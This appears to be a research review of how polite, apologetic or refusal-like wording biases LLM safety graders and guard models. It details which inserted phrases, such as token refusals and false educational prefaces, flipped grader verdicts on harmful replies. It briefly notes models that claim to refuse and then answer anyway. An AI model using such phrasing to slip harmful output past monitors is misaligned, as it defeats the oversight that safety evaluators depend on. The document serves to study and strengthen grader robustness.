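# Do polite, helpful-sounding transcripts bias LLM graders on safety judgments?

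## How language models grade safety, and where tone can interfere

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, need to check whether those models behave safely. For example, a model should refuse to explain how to make a weapon, respond properly to a person in crisis, and keep within its permissions when it handles files or payments. Other language models, called graders (or "LLM judges" in many papers), now do much of this checking. A developer gives a grader some output and written instructions, and the grader returns a verdict. According to *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026), graders are the primary way to evaluate safety at scale, yet researchers rarely test them beyond checking how often they agree with people on simple benchmarks.

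A grader works from text, and the same substance can be worded very differently. One model may curtly decline a dangerous request, while another supplies the instructions with an apology and a warning. If the apology affects the grader's verdict, the safety score partly measures politeness.

### What a grader receives and returns

In the simplest setup, the grader gets one request, one reply and a rubric (the written grading instructions). In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a rubric with two yes/no questions: whether the reply refused, and whether it supplied operationally useful content that advanced the harmful request. They capped most graders' output at 16 tokens (word fragments), enough for the two answers but not for reasoning.

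To rank models, developers often instead show the grader two replies to the same request. The grader picks the safer reply or declares a tie, and the developer counts the wins. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) used 2,303 such pairs, each also compared by three human annotators.

An agent is a model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a file system or a payment service. Grading one requires a longer transcript, which contains its messages, its tool calls and the results. *UniACE* (2026) reproduces a typical grading prompt, taken from the benchmark Agent-SafetyBench. The grader gets a description of the environment and the whole dialogue, including the agent's actions, and must answer "safe" or "unsafe" with an analysis. Such a transcript mixes the agent's account of its work with the log of what it did. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) pairs the grader's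 label for the whole episode with a mechanical check, in which software records whether the agent called any tool on a predefined unsafe list. Politeness could change the label but not the result of the check. However, the check catches only dangers that somebody listed beforehand.

Some graders choose between safe and unsafe, while others add a middle label, "controversial", as *SalamahBench* (2026) describes. Others return a number. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), the grader scores an agent's helpfulness from 0 to 3 according to how likely it is that the agent accomplished the task. Tone effects are easier to detect in a score, which can shift by half a point, than in a two-way label, which changes only when the grader's judgment crosses the boundary between safe and unsafe.

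### Guard models, and why anyone uses graders

A guard model is a language model trained specifically to classify content as safe or unsafe. Companies use guard models to filter content in their products, and researchers use them to score benchmarks. Meta's Llama Guard is an early example (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, *Llama Guard*, 2023). Its input has four parts: a list of harm categories, a statement of whose messages to classify (the user's or the model's), the conversation, and the output format. The model then prints "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. Because the first token gives the decision, its probability can be used as a score. *AprielGuard* (2025) lists several later families, including Granite Guardian, Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard.

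Unlike older classifiers, the last of these takes a written policy together with the content and reasons its way to a label, so a developer can change the policy without retraining the model, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). This approach is slower and more expensive. OpenAI reports that an internal tool of the same design used up to 16% of total compute in some of its launches, and that the company first runs small, fast classifiers to decide which content to examine more closely.

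Human evaluation is costly and too slow to use during development, according to Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant. For example, Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, collected 45,984 conversations for one screening pass and used pairs of graders to identify the refusals; a human author labeled 100 replies as a check. The experiment by Zhou and colleagues needed about 23,000 verdicts from language models before any repeat runs, and the bill was less than $10.

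Cost also decides which models do the grading. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested mainly small, cheap models because developers deploy such models when speed and throughput rule out the largest ones. Small models can be less accurate. When *SafePro* (2026) tested two guard models on unsafe instructions for professional tasks, one detected 50.5% of them and the other 10.9%. Tone has nothing to do with that result, and graders can fail for many other reasons.

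### Four things that "sounds helpful" runs together

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to refund a duplicate payment, and the agent replies, "Happy to sort this out for you! Your manager has approved the refund, and I believe it has gone through."

The cheerful opening is tone, which is how a text sounds with its claims held fixed. The user would lose no information if it were deleted. The manager's approval is an added claim. It may be false, but if true it bears on whether the agent was allowed to act, so a grader that considers it is not simply reacting to style. "I believe" is a hedge, which looks like tone and often works as politeness but also indicates how far the user should trust the statement. Real help depends on the environment state, in this case whether the payment system shows a refund, regardless of the message's wording.

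Zhou and colleagues separate tone-only additions, such as a moralizing close, from claim-adding ones, such as a false statement that the material is for an accredited university course. The distinction is useful but imperfect. They classify an opening about having "thought carefully about the potential for harm" as tone-only, but it also makes a claim, if only about the model itself, so a strict reader would count fewer of their additions as tone-only than they do.

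The model that writes the reply can also sound friendly without giving real help. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports the effect described in its title. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed that models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer anyway, or do the reverse, so they coded compliance by what the reply delivered rather than what the model said it was doing.

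### Tone bias, flip rate and noise floor

Write *J*(*c*, *t*) for the verdict that a grader gives, under a fixed rubric, to a text with content *c* and tone *t*. The grader is free of tone bias if

*J*(*c*, *t*) = *J*(*c*, *t*′)

for every content *c* and every pair of tones *t* and *t*′. The condition does not require the verdict to be right. A grader that labels everything "safe" satisfies it perfectly. For a pair of replies that differ only in tone, the matching requirement is that the grader declare a tie or, failing that, favor each version equally often.

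Because tone always comes with content, researchers test its effect by counterfactual rewording, in which they grade the same content in two different wordings and compare the verdicts. The flip rate is the share of originally correct verdicts that change when only the wording changes. For example, if a grader correctly labels 200 harmful replies "unsafe", and 10 of those verdicts change to "safe" once each reply opens with a courteous sentence, the flip rate is 10/200, or 5%. Zhou and colleagues start from correct verdicts so that every counted flip is a new error. However, the measure misses corrections. If the courteous sentence made the grader more likely to label replies "unsafe", and so corrected some of its wrong verdicts, the flip rate would not count those changes even though tone had affected the grading.

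A grader's noise floor is how often it changes its verdict when it sees the identical input again. Researchers usually run graders at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness, but Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant still found that 0% to 5.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the grader. They trace part of this to servers that process requests in varying batches, which slightly alters the arithmetic. Such small changes should matter mostly where the grader was close to undecided.

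A flip rate means little until someone compares it with this floor. Weng and colleagues subtract one from the other and call the result the excess flip rate. (Their own experiments reword the rubric and keep the transcript fixed, but the subtraction works the same way when the transcript is what varies.) Two details affect the comparison:

- The floor has more than one definition. Zhou and colleagues grade each original reply three times and count the share of replies whose three verdicts are not all the same. Weng and colleagues also run three times but count disagreeing pairs of verdicts. When a two-way grader splits two to one, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so the pairwise figure is always two-thirds of the other. The highest floor that Zhou and colleagues measured, 4.8%, would be 3.2% by the pairwise count. A flip is itself a disagreement between two verdicts, which makes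 the pairwise figure the closer match and the other one the stricter hurdle.
- Rewording may make the grader less steady as well as more lenient. To tell these apart, Zhou and colleagues also graded the reworded text three times for their largest effects and took the majority verdict.

### Why an apology can pass for safety

There is good reason to expect tone bias even before running an experiment. Models have often refused dangerous requests with an apology, so many replies that people label safe begin with "I'm sorry". The apology therefore predicts safety, although it isn't what makes the reply safe.

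OpenAI's account of older classifiers shows how a model could learn this bias. Developers train such a classifier on thousands of examples labeled safe or unsafe. The classifier isn't given the policy behind the labels, so it has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. This procedure doesn't distinguish features that make a reply safe from features that merely tend to accompany safe replies. It is less clear how the bias would arise in general chat models used as graders. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant conclude that these models also rely on statistical association, but they infer this from shifts in the verdicts, which went as far as a near-total preference for the apologizing copy, and did not observe the mechanism.

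An invented example shows why the usual check would miss the problem. Human annotators have labeled 100 replies, half of them safe:

| | Apologizes | Does not apologize |
|---|---|---|
| 50 safe replies | 40 | 10 |
| 50 unsafe replies | 5 | 45 |

The rule "an apology means safe, no apology means unsafe" correctly labels 40 of the safe replies and 45 of the unsafe ones, so it agrees with the humans on 85 of 100 without using any other content. Adding an apology to the start of all 50 unsafe replies flips all 45 of its correct "unsafe" verdicts, so the flip rate is 100% and agreement drops to 40 of 100.

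High agreement with people therefore does not prove that a grader judges content. Evidence from real graders partly supports this. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 graders whose agreement with humans ranged from 62% to 71%, and those with higher agreement were not reliably more resistant to added phrases.

Published research has used rules nearly this crude. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) identified refusals by their opening words, from a list that includes "sorry", "i apologize" and "i cannot". Such a list may work for one year's models, but the wording of refusals changes. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, and that by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0 and 4%. If only 4% of the 50 safe replies in the invented example apologized, or 2 replies, the rule's agreement would fall from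 85 to 47, though the replies would be just as safe.

The apology is therefore fading as a cue, although Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, still apologized in 61% of its refusals. Other habits could replace it, since 70% of refusals in the same study gave an ethical reason and 55% offered help with something else. A grader that learned from recent refusals might well come to treat moral disapproval as a sign of a safe reply.

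### When tone is evidence

The condition *J*(*c*, *t*) = *J*(*c*, *t*′) applies only when tone is irrelevant under the rubric. Some rubrics rightly include tone as a criterion, and tone is then part of the content being judged.

Toxicity is the clearest case where a grader has to consider tone. The Llama Guard categories cover slurs and hateful sentiment, so a reply can violate them through its wording even if the facts it states about a group of people are accurate.

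Replies to people in distress are harder to grade, because tone matters but isn't enough. Li and colleagues found moral disapproval in around 40% of refusals of requests about suicide and self-harm, although clinical guidance calls for a nonjudgmental attitude. A grader may therefore be right to mark such a reply down for harshness. But under the Llama Guard guidelines, a reply to someone who expresses an intent to harm themselves fails if it lacks links to health resources, "even if entirely supportive".

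One way to reduce tone's effect on safety grades is to score tone and safety separately. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, rated 2,100 replies from three OpenAI models on separate scales for empathy, crisis detection and the safety of the advice. Average empathy barely differed between models, ranging from 8.73 to 8.83 out of 10. Crisis detection rose from 8.41 in the oldest model to 9.20 in the newest, while advice safety fell from 9.70 to 9.28. A single warmth score would have hidden both changes. A language model did the scoring, however, so tone could have affected these results too. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that graders are less reliable on subjective criteria, which surely include empathy, so separate scales do not fully solve the problem.

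Graders may also make the opposite mistake and penalize honest expressions of uncertainty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that every grader it tested was biased against phrases that signal the writer's confidence, and more strongly against those that express doubt. When the doubt is warranted, such a phrase is part of a correct answer. For example, an agent that writes "I could not confirm that the refund went through" tells the user something true and useful, and a grader that prefers the confident version rewards the agent for leaving it out.

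## Experiments that add polite or apologetic text to an unchanged reply

Several research teams leave the reply unchanged and attach a sentence or two to it. Any harmful content is still there word for word, so a grader that correctly called the reply unsafe has no reason to change its verdict. A paraphrase, by contrast, can drop a detail or soften an instruction, so a grader that changes its verdict on a reworded reply may have responded to a real difference. The replies with added text are somewhat artificial. Few replies open with a refusal and continue with complete instructions, although Li and colleagues did observe models that announce a refusal and then answer anyway.

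### A reply against its own altered copy

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran the largest such experiment on graders that compare two replies. Safety specialists wrote 576 prompts about child sexual abuse material, sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B, supplied the replies, which made up 2,303 pairs. Half the pairs concern child sexual abuse material, and only 108 concern self-harm. The 11 graders came from five model families current in 2024 (Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral), with at least one larger and one smaller model from each.

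The experiment covered five features of a reply:

- *Apology*: an opening sentence in which the model says sorry and declines to respond.
- *Authority*: a fake source.
- *Closing offer*: a friendly last sentence that offers further help.
- *Length*: a wordier paraphrase, written by the Command R model.
- *Position*: the same two replies in the opposite order.

Only the first three add text to an unchanged reply. The apology adds a claim as well as changing the tone, because it states a refusal. That statement is false whenever an answer follows.

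In the first test, the grader saw a reply next to an altered copy of it, in both orders, and had to pick the safer one or declare a tie. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant treat a tie as the correct answer. They report the net win rate, the percentage of comparisons the altered copy won minus the percentage it lost. It ranges from −100, when the grader always prefers the original, to +100, when it always prefers the altered copy. Zero means either that the grader declared only ties or that its errors balanced out.

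The second test used real pairs, with replies from two different models. The researchers recorded how often each model won, added the feature to all of one model's replies, and measured how far that model's win rate moved. They then did the same for the other model and averaged the two shifts. The results for the apology and the closing offer were as follows:

| Grader | Apology: net win rate against own copy | Apology: win-rate shift (points) | Closing offer: net win rate against own copy | Closing offer: win-rate shift (points) |
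|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −14 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 | −1 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | −17 | −1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | −4 | 0 |

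Nine of the 11 graders clearly preferred the apologizing copy. GPT-4 Turbo's net rate of 97 means it chose that copy at least 97% of the time. Middling rates are more ambiguous, since Claude 3 Sonnet's 46 could mean that the apologizing copy won 46% of comparisons and tied the rest, or that it won 73% and lost 27%.

Command R, by contrast, favored the copy without the apology. It also marked down the fake source by 48 points and favored whichever copy came second by 36, so it seems to have had trouble recognizing ties in general. The larger Command R Plus was close to perfect on every feature in this test.

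A false refusal changes what the reply asserts, so a tie isn't obviously correct. But if the refusal affects the reply's safety, it arguably makes it slightly worse by misdescribing what follows. It is hard to see why it would make the same harmful text safer, let alone in 97% of comparisons.

### When the two replies come from different models

The second test is closer to practice, since nobody evaluating models would show a grader two copies of the same reply. The apology has a much smaller effect there, though still large enough to matter. GPT-4 Turbo, which had a net rate of 97 in the first test, shows a win-rate shift of 15 points in the second, enough to raise a model from winning 45% of its comparisons to winning 60%. Nine of the 11 graders moved by more than 2 points, the threshold that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose for a notable effect. When they reran the unaltered comparisons,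 no grader's overall win rate changed by more than 0.6 points, so noise can't explain shifts of this size.

The shift probably understates how much an apology helps a harmful reply. The researchers added the apology to every reply from a model, including refusals, where a second refusal presumably changes little.

Smaller graders, which developers often choose to save money, were generally more sensitive to the added text. The shift was 12 points for Llama 3 8B compared with 6 for the 70B version, and 10 for Claude 3 Haiku compared with 4 for Sonnet. The Mistral and Command R families showed the same pattern, while the two sizes of GPT-4o barely differed.

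The order of the two replies had an even larger effect than the apology, moving win rates by up to 29 points. This effect is unrelated to tone, and an evaluator can cancel most of it by running each comparison in both orders, as Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did when they tested the other features. Evaluators have no equally simple way to cancel the effect of apologies when one model apologizes more than another.

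### A closing offer of help changes almost nothing

Of the five features, the closing offer is the closest to "sounding helpful", and it had almost no effect. When graders compared a reply containing the offer with the same reply without it, eight of the 11 stayed within 5 points of zero. Claude 3 Haiku somewhat favored the offer, while Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo penalized it. On real pairs, no grader moved by more than 2 points.

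Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had reasons to expect a larger effect from the friendly ending. Offers to help with something else, like apologies, commonly accompany refusals in safety data, so graders could have learned the same shortcut. They also considered the halo effect, people's tendency to let one good impression color their judgment of unrelated qualities. The near-null result suggests that graders don't favor the apology simply because it is courteous. GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the copy with the apology, but it mildly preferred the copy without the friendly ending.

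However, a single stock sentence at the end makes a reply sound only slightly more helpful, and a reply that is warm throughout might affect graders differently.

Adding a fake source did not help much either, and most graders marked down replies that had one. A wordier paraphrase moved win rates by at most 2 points. The finding on length may depend on the grading prompt, because one of its two worked examples gave the answer "Tie" for a reply and a longer paraphrase of it. This taught graders to ignore length, and the prompt had no such example for apologies.

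### The same question with a yes/no verdict

Many safety benchmarks show the grader one reply at a time and count how many it calls unsafe. Zhou and colleagues tested this setup with 600 replies, half harmful and half refusals, from JailbreakBench, a public collection of attempts to trick models into giving harmful answers. The researchers wrote nine fixed additions, six to make a harmful reply sound more responsible and three to make a refusal sound dangerous. They attached each addition to the start or end of 300 replies and used a program to confirm that all 2,700 altered texts still contained the original reply byte for byte.

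Eight graders judged every version. One was a simple keyword rule, included for comparison. GPT-4o-mini served as two graders, with two different rubrics. DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen-Plus and Claude Haiku 4.5 used the first of those rubrics, and the remaining two were guard models, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The table gives the flip rates, in percent, for the additions to harmful replies, with GPT-4o-mini under the first rubric:

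| Addition | GPT-4o-mini | Llama Guard 4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Qwen-Plus | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer (tone) | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| Ethical reflection (tone) | 4.8 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Show of safety reasoning (tone) | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Moralizing close (tone) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
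| Educational preface (claim) | 1.0 | 12.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Token refusal (claim) | 19.9 | 8.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| *Noise floor* | *0.5* | *0.3* | *1.0* | *1.5* | *0.8* | *4.8* |

The token refusal apologizes, declines, and then introduces the unchanged harmful text as a hypothetical. It flipped 58 of GPT-4o-mini's 291 correct "unsafe" verdicts. To check that such changes have a direction, Zhou and colleagues counted verdicts that moved either way across all the harmful replies. If the addition merely made the grader erratic, moves toward "safe" and toward "unsafe" should roughly balance. Here 58 verdicts moved toward "safe" and 2 toward "unsafe". The rate stayed at 18.2% when the researchers took the majority of three gradings. The rubric had explicitly told the grader to judge content rather than tone, and to treat a refusal followed by usable detail as unsafe. (A shorter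 rubric brought the rate down to 1.7%.)

Llama Guard 4 was vulnerable to a different addition, an educational preface that falsely presents the material as part of an authorized course. The preface flipped 34 of its 277 correct verdicts (12%), but only 1% of GPT-4o-mini's. A developer who tested a grader with only one of these two additions could easily conclude that the grader was sound.

The additions had little measurable effect on the remaining graders. The token refusal flipped 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts, less than that grader's noise floor. None of the nine additions flipped more than 1.2% of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's verdicts, which is also below its noise floor. DeepSeek-Chat was so inconsistent on identical inputs that its flip rates can't be used to measure the effect of tone.

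Claude Haiku 4.5 was about as stable as the safeguard model, although it and the other chat models had only 16 tokens to reach a verdict and the safeguard model had up to 4,000. So a model doesn't need lengthy reasoning to be stable. Building a model specifically for safety classification doesn't guarantee stability either, as Llama Guard 4 shows.

### Tone alone compared with added claims

In Zhou and colleagues' pooled results, the five tone-only additions flip 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. The rate is no higher than 0.6% for any other language-model grader. The four additions that make a claim flip 6.2% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 5.3% of Llama Guard 4's.

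These averages include additions to refusals, which had little effect on either grader. The contrast between tone and claims is stronger for harmful replies alone. A simple average of the table's rates for those replies gives 2.5% for tone and 10.5% for claims on GPT-4o-mini, and 1.9% for tone and 10.3% for claims on Llama Guard 4.

Even so, only a few claims had a large effect, and only on some graders, so the results don't support a general rule that claims matter more than tone. Almost all of GPT-4o-mini's errors in the claim group come from the token refusal. The other three additions that make claims average about 1.2%, less than the tone-only group.

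The tone-only effects are also less certain statistically. The largest comes from the ethical reflection, an opening in which the model claims to have weighed the ethics of the request. On GPT-4o-mini, it moved 14 verdicts toward "safe" and 5 toward "unsafe". Chance would produce an imbalance at least that large about 6% of the time for a single addition, and much more often for at least one of nine, so the result isn't significant after the usual correction for multiple tests. Llama Guard 4's split of 10 to 1 also narrowly misses significance after correction.

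Adding the opening ethical reflection flipped 14 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on these replies, while regrading the originals to measure the noise floor produced no disagreements. This is good evidence that the opening affects GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, but there is weaker evidence that it consistently makes them more lenient.

The true effect of tone may be smaller than 2%, because the ethical reflection and two other "tone-only" additions contain claims. The show of safety reasoning includes a claim about the model's deliberation, and the disclaimer includes one about an educational purpose.

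### Additions that made graders stricter

Adding cautious language sometimes led graders to label harmful replies "unsafe" after they had labeled them "safe". When Zhou and colleagues added a disclaimer, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 10 verdicts from "safe" to "unsafe" and none the other way. Adding a show of safety reasoning had exactly the same effect. Llama Guard 4 had missed 23 of the 300 harmful replies, but it labeled 16 of those 23 "unsafe" when the reply ended with a moralizing close, which warns the reader that the information is dangerous.

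All of these changes were corrections, so they show up as 0.0 in the flip-rate table. The grader plausibly treats a warning about dangerous content as evidence that the content is present, and a polite refusal as evidence that it is absent. The warning is fairly reliable evidence, because harmless replies rarely carry one. Both additions sound responsible, so how responsible a reply sounds would not by itself predict the results.

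Adding text to refusals had a similar effect. After Zhou and colleagues added a lecture about how harmful such requests can be, Qwen-Plus changed nine mistaken "unsafe" verdicts to "safe" and made no new errors.

### How far the human check and the sample reach

Zhou and colleagues had two annotators check 145 items, 100 of which were flips. The annotators agreed that the additions had left the content unchanged in every case, and 90 of the 100 flips were grader errors. In the other 10, the benchmark had labeled a reply as a refusal although it contained usable harmful content.

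The 90% figure is less informative than it looks, because 51 of the flips came from the keyword rule, which is plainly a poor grader. However, the rule made all its errors on refusals. The sample also included 44 harmful replies that language-model graders had let through after text was added. The human labels confirmed all 44 as errors, and this is the part of the check that matters for the results above. The check's main weakness is its limited independence, since one of the paper's authors labeled every item and the second annotator, from the same laboratory, saw only 40.

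The graders are also small or mid-sized models, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest current models. The replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B, all at least two generations old, and about 60% of the replies break off mid-sentence. The study covers only single replies, not agent transcripts. The two most effective additions each combine several elements. The token refusal contains an apology, a refusal and a hypothetical framing, and the experiment can't show which of these changed the grader's judgment.

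### Separating the apology from the refusal

A study of guard models gets closer to an answer. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, inserted short sentences into 282 harmful replies from a public test set and recorded how often nine guard models changed their verdict from harmful to harmless. They used no hypothetical framing, and they tested parts of the sentences separately on one guard model, WildGuard-7B:

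| Text inserted at the start | Harmful replies whose verdict changed to harmless |
|---|---|
| Apology alone | 7.1% |
| Beginning of a refusal | 4.6% |
| Complete refusal | 21.4% |
| Apology and complete refusal | 37.7% |
| Any of three neutral sentences | 0.7% |

The refusal caused most of the effect on this guard model, but the apology had some effect alone and added 16 points when combined with the refusal. For the other eight guard models, adding the apology to the refusal changed the result by at most 4 points, and three of them became slightly harder to mislead.

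Feng and colleagues calculate these percentages from all the harmful replies, including those the guard model had already missed, so they aren't comparable to Zhou and colleagues' flip rates. WildGuard-7B caught only 67% of the harmful replies in their original form. By Zhou and colleagues' measure, the apologetic refusal flipped 56% of the model's correct verdicts, and the apology alone flipped about 11%.

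Two of the inserted sentences test whether friendliness itself affects verdicts. One adds a greeting and an offer of assistance to the refusal. Compared with the plain refusal, it misled four of seven guard models slightly less often and the other three more often, so the greeting had no consistent effect. The other, one of the neutral sentences, announces the requested information. It changed at most 2.5% of verdicts for eight guard models and 5.1% for the ninth, which reacted just as strongly to an irrelevant fact about geography. These results, together with those for the closing offer that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested, suggest that guard models and general graders respond far more to signs of refusal than to signs of helpfulness.

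Feng and colleagues also looked for a cause in the training data. WildGuard's dataset contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labeled "unharmful". In the training data for GuardReasoner, another model family, 99.4% of refusals have that label. Training on such examples does not reward a model for checking what follows the refusal.

Two other guard models were trained on Aegis2, a dataset with 5,200 added safe replies that include outright refusals as well as replies that offer alternatives, explain harms or change the subject. Refusal sentences misled these two models hardly more often than neutral sentences did. This fits the explanation well but doesn't prove it, because the guard models differ in other respects and Feng and colleagues did not retrain the same model on both kinds of data.

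An inserted refusal can lead a guard model to judge a reply harmless even when the model doesn't newly classify the reply as a refusal. WildGuard-7B labels refusals separately from harm. In 62% of the cases where an inserted refusal changed its harm verdict, the refusal label also changed to "refusal". For the larger of two Qwen3Guard models, the figure was only 19%.

### Why 97 and 2 can both be right

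An apology gave GPT-4 Turbo a net preference of 97 in one experiment, while tone-only additions flipped about 2% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts in another. A toy model shows how such different numbers can come from similar graders. Suppose that a grader gives each reply a safety score

*s* = *c* + *b*,

where *c* depends on the content and *b* is a small bonus for a reassuring tone. The bonus is zero if the reassuring sentence is absent. The grader then uses the score in one of two ways:

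- For a single reply, it answers "unsafe" if *s* is below a fixed threshold.
- For two replies, it picks the one with the higher score, or declares a tie if the scores are within half a point of each other.

When a reply meets its own altered copy, *c* is the same on both sides and cancels out. The difference between the scores is exactly *b*, so any bonus above half a point wins every comparison, however harmful the reply. Against a fixed threshold, the bonus changes the verdict only if the content score was already within *b* points of the line. To put numbers on this, suppose that the harmful replies the grader catches are spread evenly from 0 to 50 points below the threshold, and that the content scores of real pairs differ by anything from −50 to 50 points, again spread evenly:

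| Tone bonus *b* (invented) | Net win rate against own copy | Win-rate shift on real pairs | Flip rate against a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | 0 | 0.4 points | 0.8% |
| 1 point | 100 | 1 point | 2% |
| 10 points | 100 | 10 points | 20% |

A one-point bonus produces a perfect score in one test and a flip rate of 2% in another. The first column of results also jumps from 0 to 100. Comparing a reply with its own copy therefore detects even a small bias but measures its size poorly. Real graders fall between the extremes, presumably because the bonus varies from reply to reply.

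Both experiments tested GPT-4o-mini, so their results on real data can be compared, though only roughly because the replies and grading prompts differed. The model's net preference for the apology was 76 when the replies were otherwise identical, while the apology shifted its win rate by 12 points on real pairs. The most similar addition that Zhou and colleagues tested, the token refusal, flipped 19.9% of its verdicts, and their tone-only additions flipped 2.1%. The design of the test therefore accounts for much of the gap between 97 and 2, and the rest comes from comparing an added claim with something closer to pure tone.

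Keeman and Keeman cite Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant for the finding that apologetic language can flip safety preferences by up to 98%, the figure in that paper's abstract, but they don't mention that it comes from pairs of nearly identical replies. A reader could easily conclude that an apology reverses almost every safety verdict, when the largest shift on real pairs was 15 points.

### Evidence for and against the toy model

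If the toy model is roughly right, flips should occur mostly among borderline replies. Several of Zhou and colleagues' results fit this prediction. GPT-4o-mini had originally missed five harmful replies from Vicuna-13B, three from Llama-2-7B, one from GPT-4 and none from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which suggests that the Vicuna and Llama-2 replies were closer to its threshold. The token refusal then flipped 39% of its correct verdicts on Vicuna replies and 26% on Llama-2 replies, but only 8% on replies from each GPT model. It also raised the rate at which the grader disagreed with itself on repeated inputs from 0.5% to 10%, as one would expect if it moved many replies close to the threshold.

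The effect also varied by subject. The token refusal flipped 13 of GPT-4o-mini's 28 correct verdicts on disinformation and none of its 17 on malware. The educational preface flipped a third of Llama Guard 4's verdicts on disinformation and none on malware. This may be because a misleading article looks more like ordinary writing than working malicious code looks like harmless code. However, the counts per category are small, and Zhou and colleagues did not measure how borderline each reply was.

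*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) provides some indirect support. Its graders' judgments changed little under various changes to their inputs on two safety benchmarks, FORTRESS and HarmBench, but changed more on a third task with several score levels. A scale with several levels has several boundaries, so more texts lie close to one of them.

Other evidence shows that the toy model is too simple in assuming the tone bonus is the same whether the grader scores replies separately or compares them. If it were the same, both methods should pick the same winner except when the scores are too close to separate. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of replies to general questions, had a model rewrite the less favored reply in a very polite and accommodating tone, and asked four open-weight graders to judge again. The preference flipped in 34.9% of cases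 when the graders compared the replies side by side, but in only 9.7% when they scored each reply from 1 to 7. Assertive and wordier rewrites gave similar results.

A coarse scale may explain part of the gap, because a small bonus can be too little to change the score. In a separate test with replies of equal quality, the same graders gave both replies identical scores 85% to 93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. The bonus may also grow when a grader compares two replies directly. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) proposed this explanation after testing graders on pairs in which the worse reply looks better on the surface. On those pairs, GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 68% of the time when comparing the replies directly and 78% when scoring them separately. On ordinary pairs, direct comparison did better, with 67% correct against 62%.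 Neither study concerned safety.

The bonus can also be negative, as it was for Command R when the added text was an apology and for Llama Guard 4 when the added text was a moralizing close. A more realistic model would need a separate bonus for each combination of grader and phrase.

A flip rate depends on both the grader and the set of replies. Most of the harmful replies that Zhou and colleagues used were clear cases, and their language-model graders called at least 93% of each source model's replies unsafe before any text was added. The same graders would probably flip more often on a benchmark of borderline replies, such as partial instructions or medical advice that is only somewhat risky.

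## Experiments that rewrite a whole reply in another tone

Researchers have a language model rewrite a whole reply in a courteous, cheerful or hesitant tone, then compare the grader's verdicts on the two versions. Unlike the fixed additions that Zhou and colleagues used, a rewrite may also change the reply's content.

### What else the rewriting model changes

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o to change one feature of a text and nothing else, and published samples of the results. One original reply asked the user what "task rabbit" meant. GPT-4o only had to make the sentiment positive, but its version begins with "Certainly!" and explains what the service does. A grader may prefer this version because it answers the user instead of asking a question. In another sample, GPT-4o had to make the sentiment negative, and it turned a list of what a criminal justice degree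 is "able to" do into a list of what it is "unable to" do. GPT-4o also corrected spelling mistakes without being told to.

Other rewriting models also change more than intended. According to *VoirDire* (2026), GPT-4 rewrites meant to add formatting or references to an answer "can also rephrase or expand" it. Tripathi and colleagues found a 34.9% flip rate for polite rewrites of weaker replies, but there too the rewriting model may have added more than politeness.

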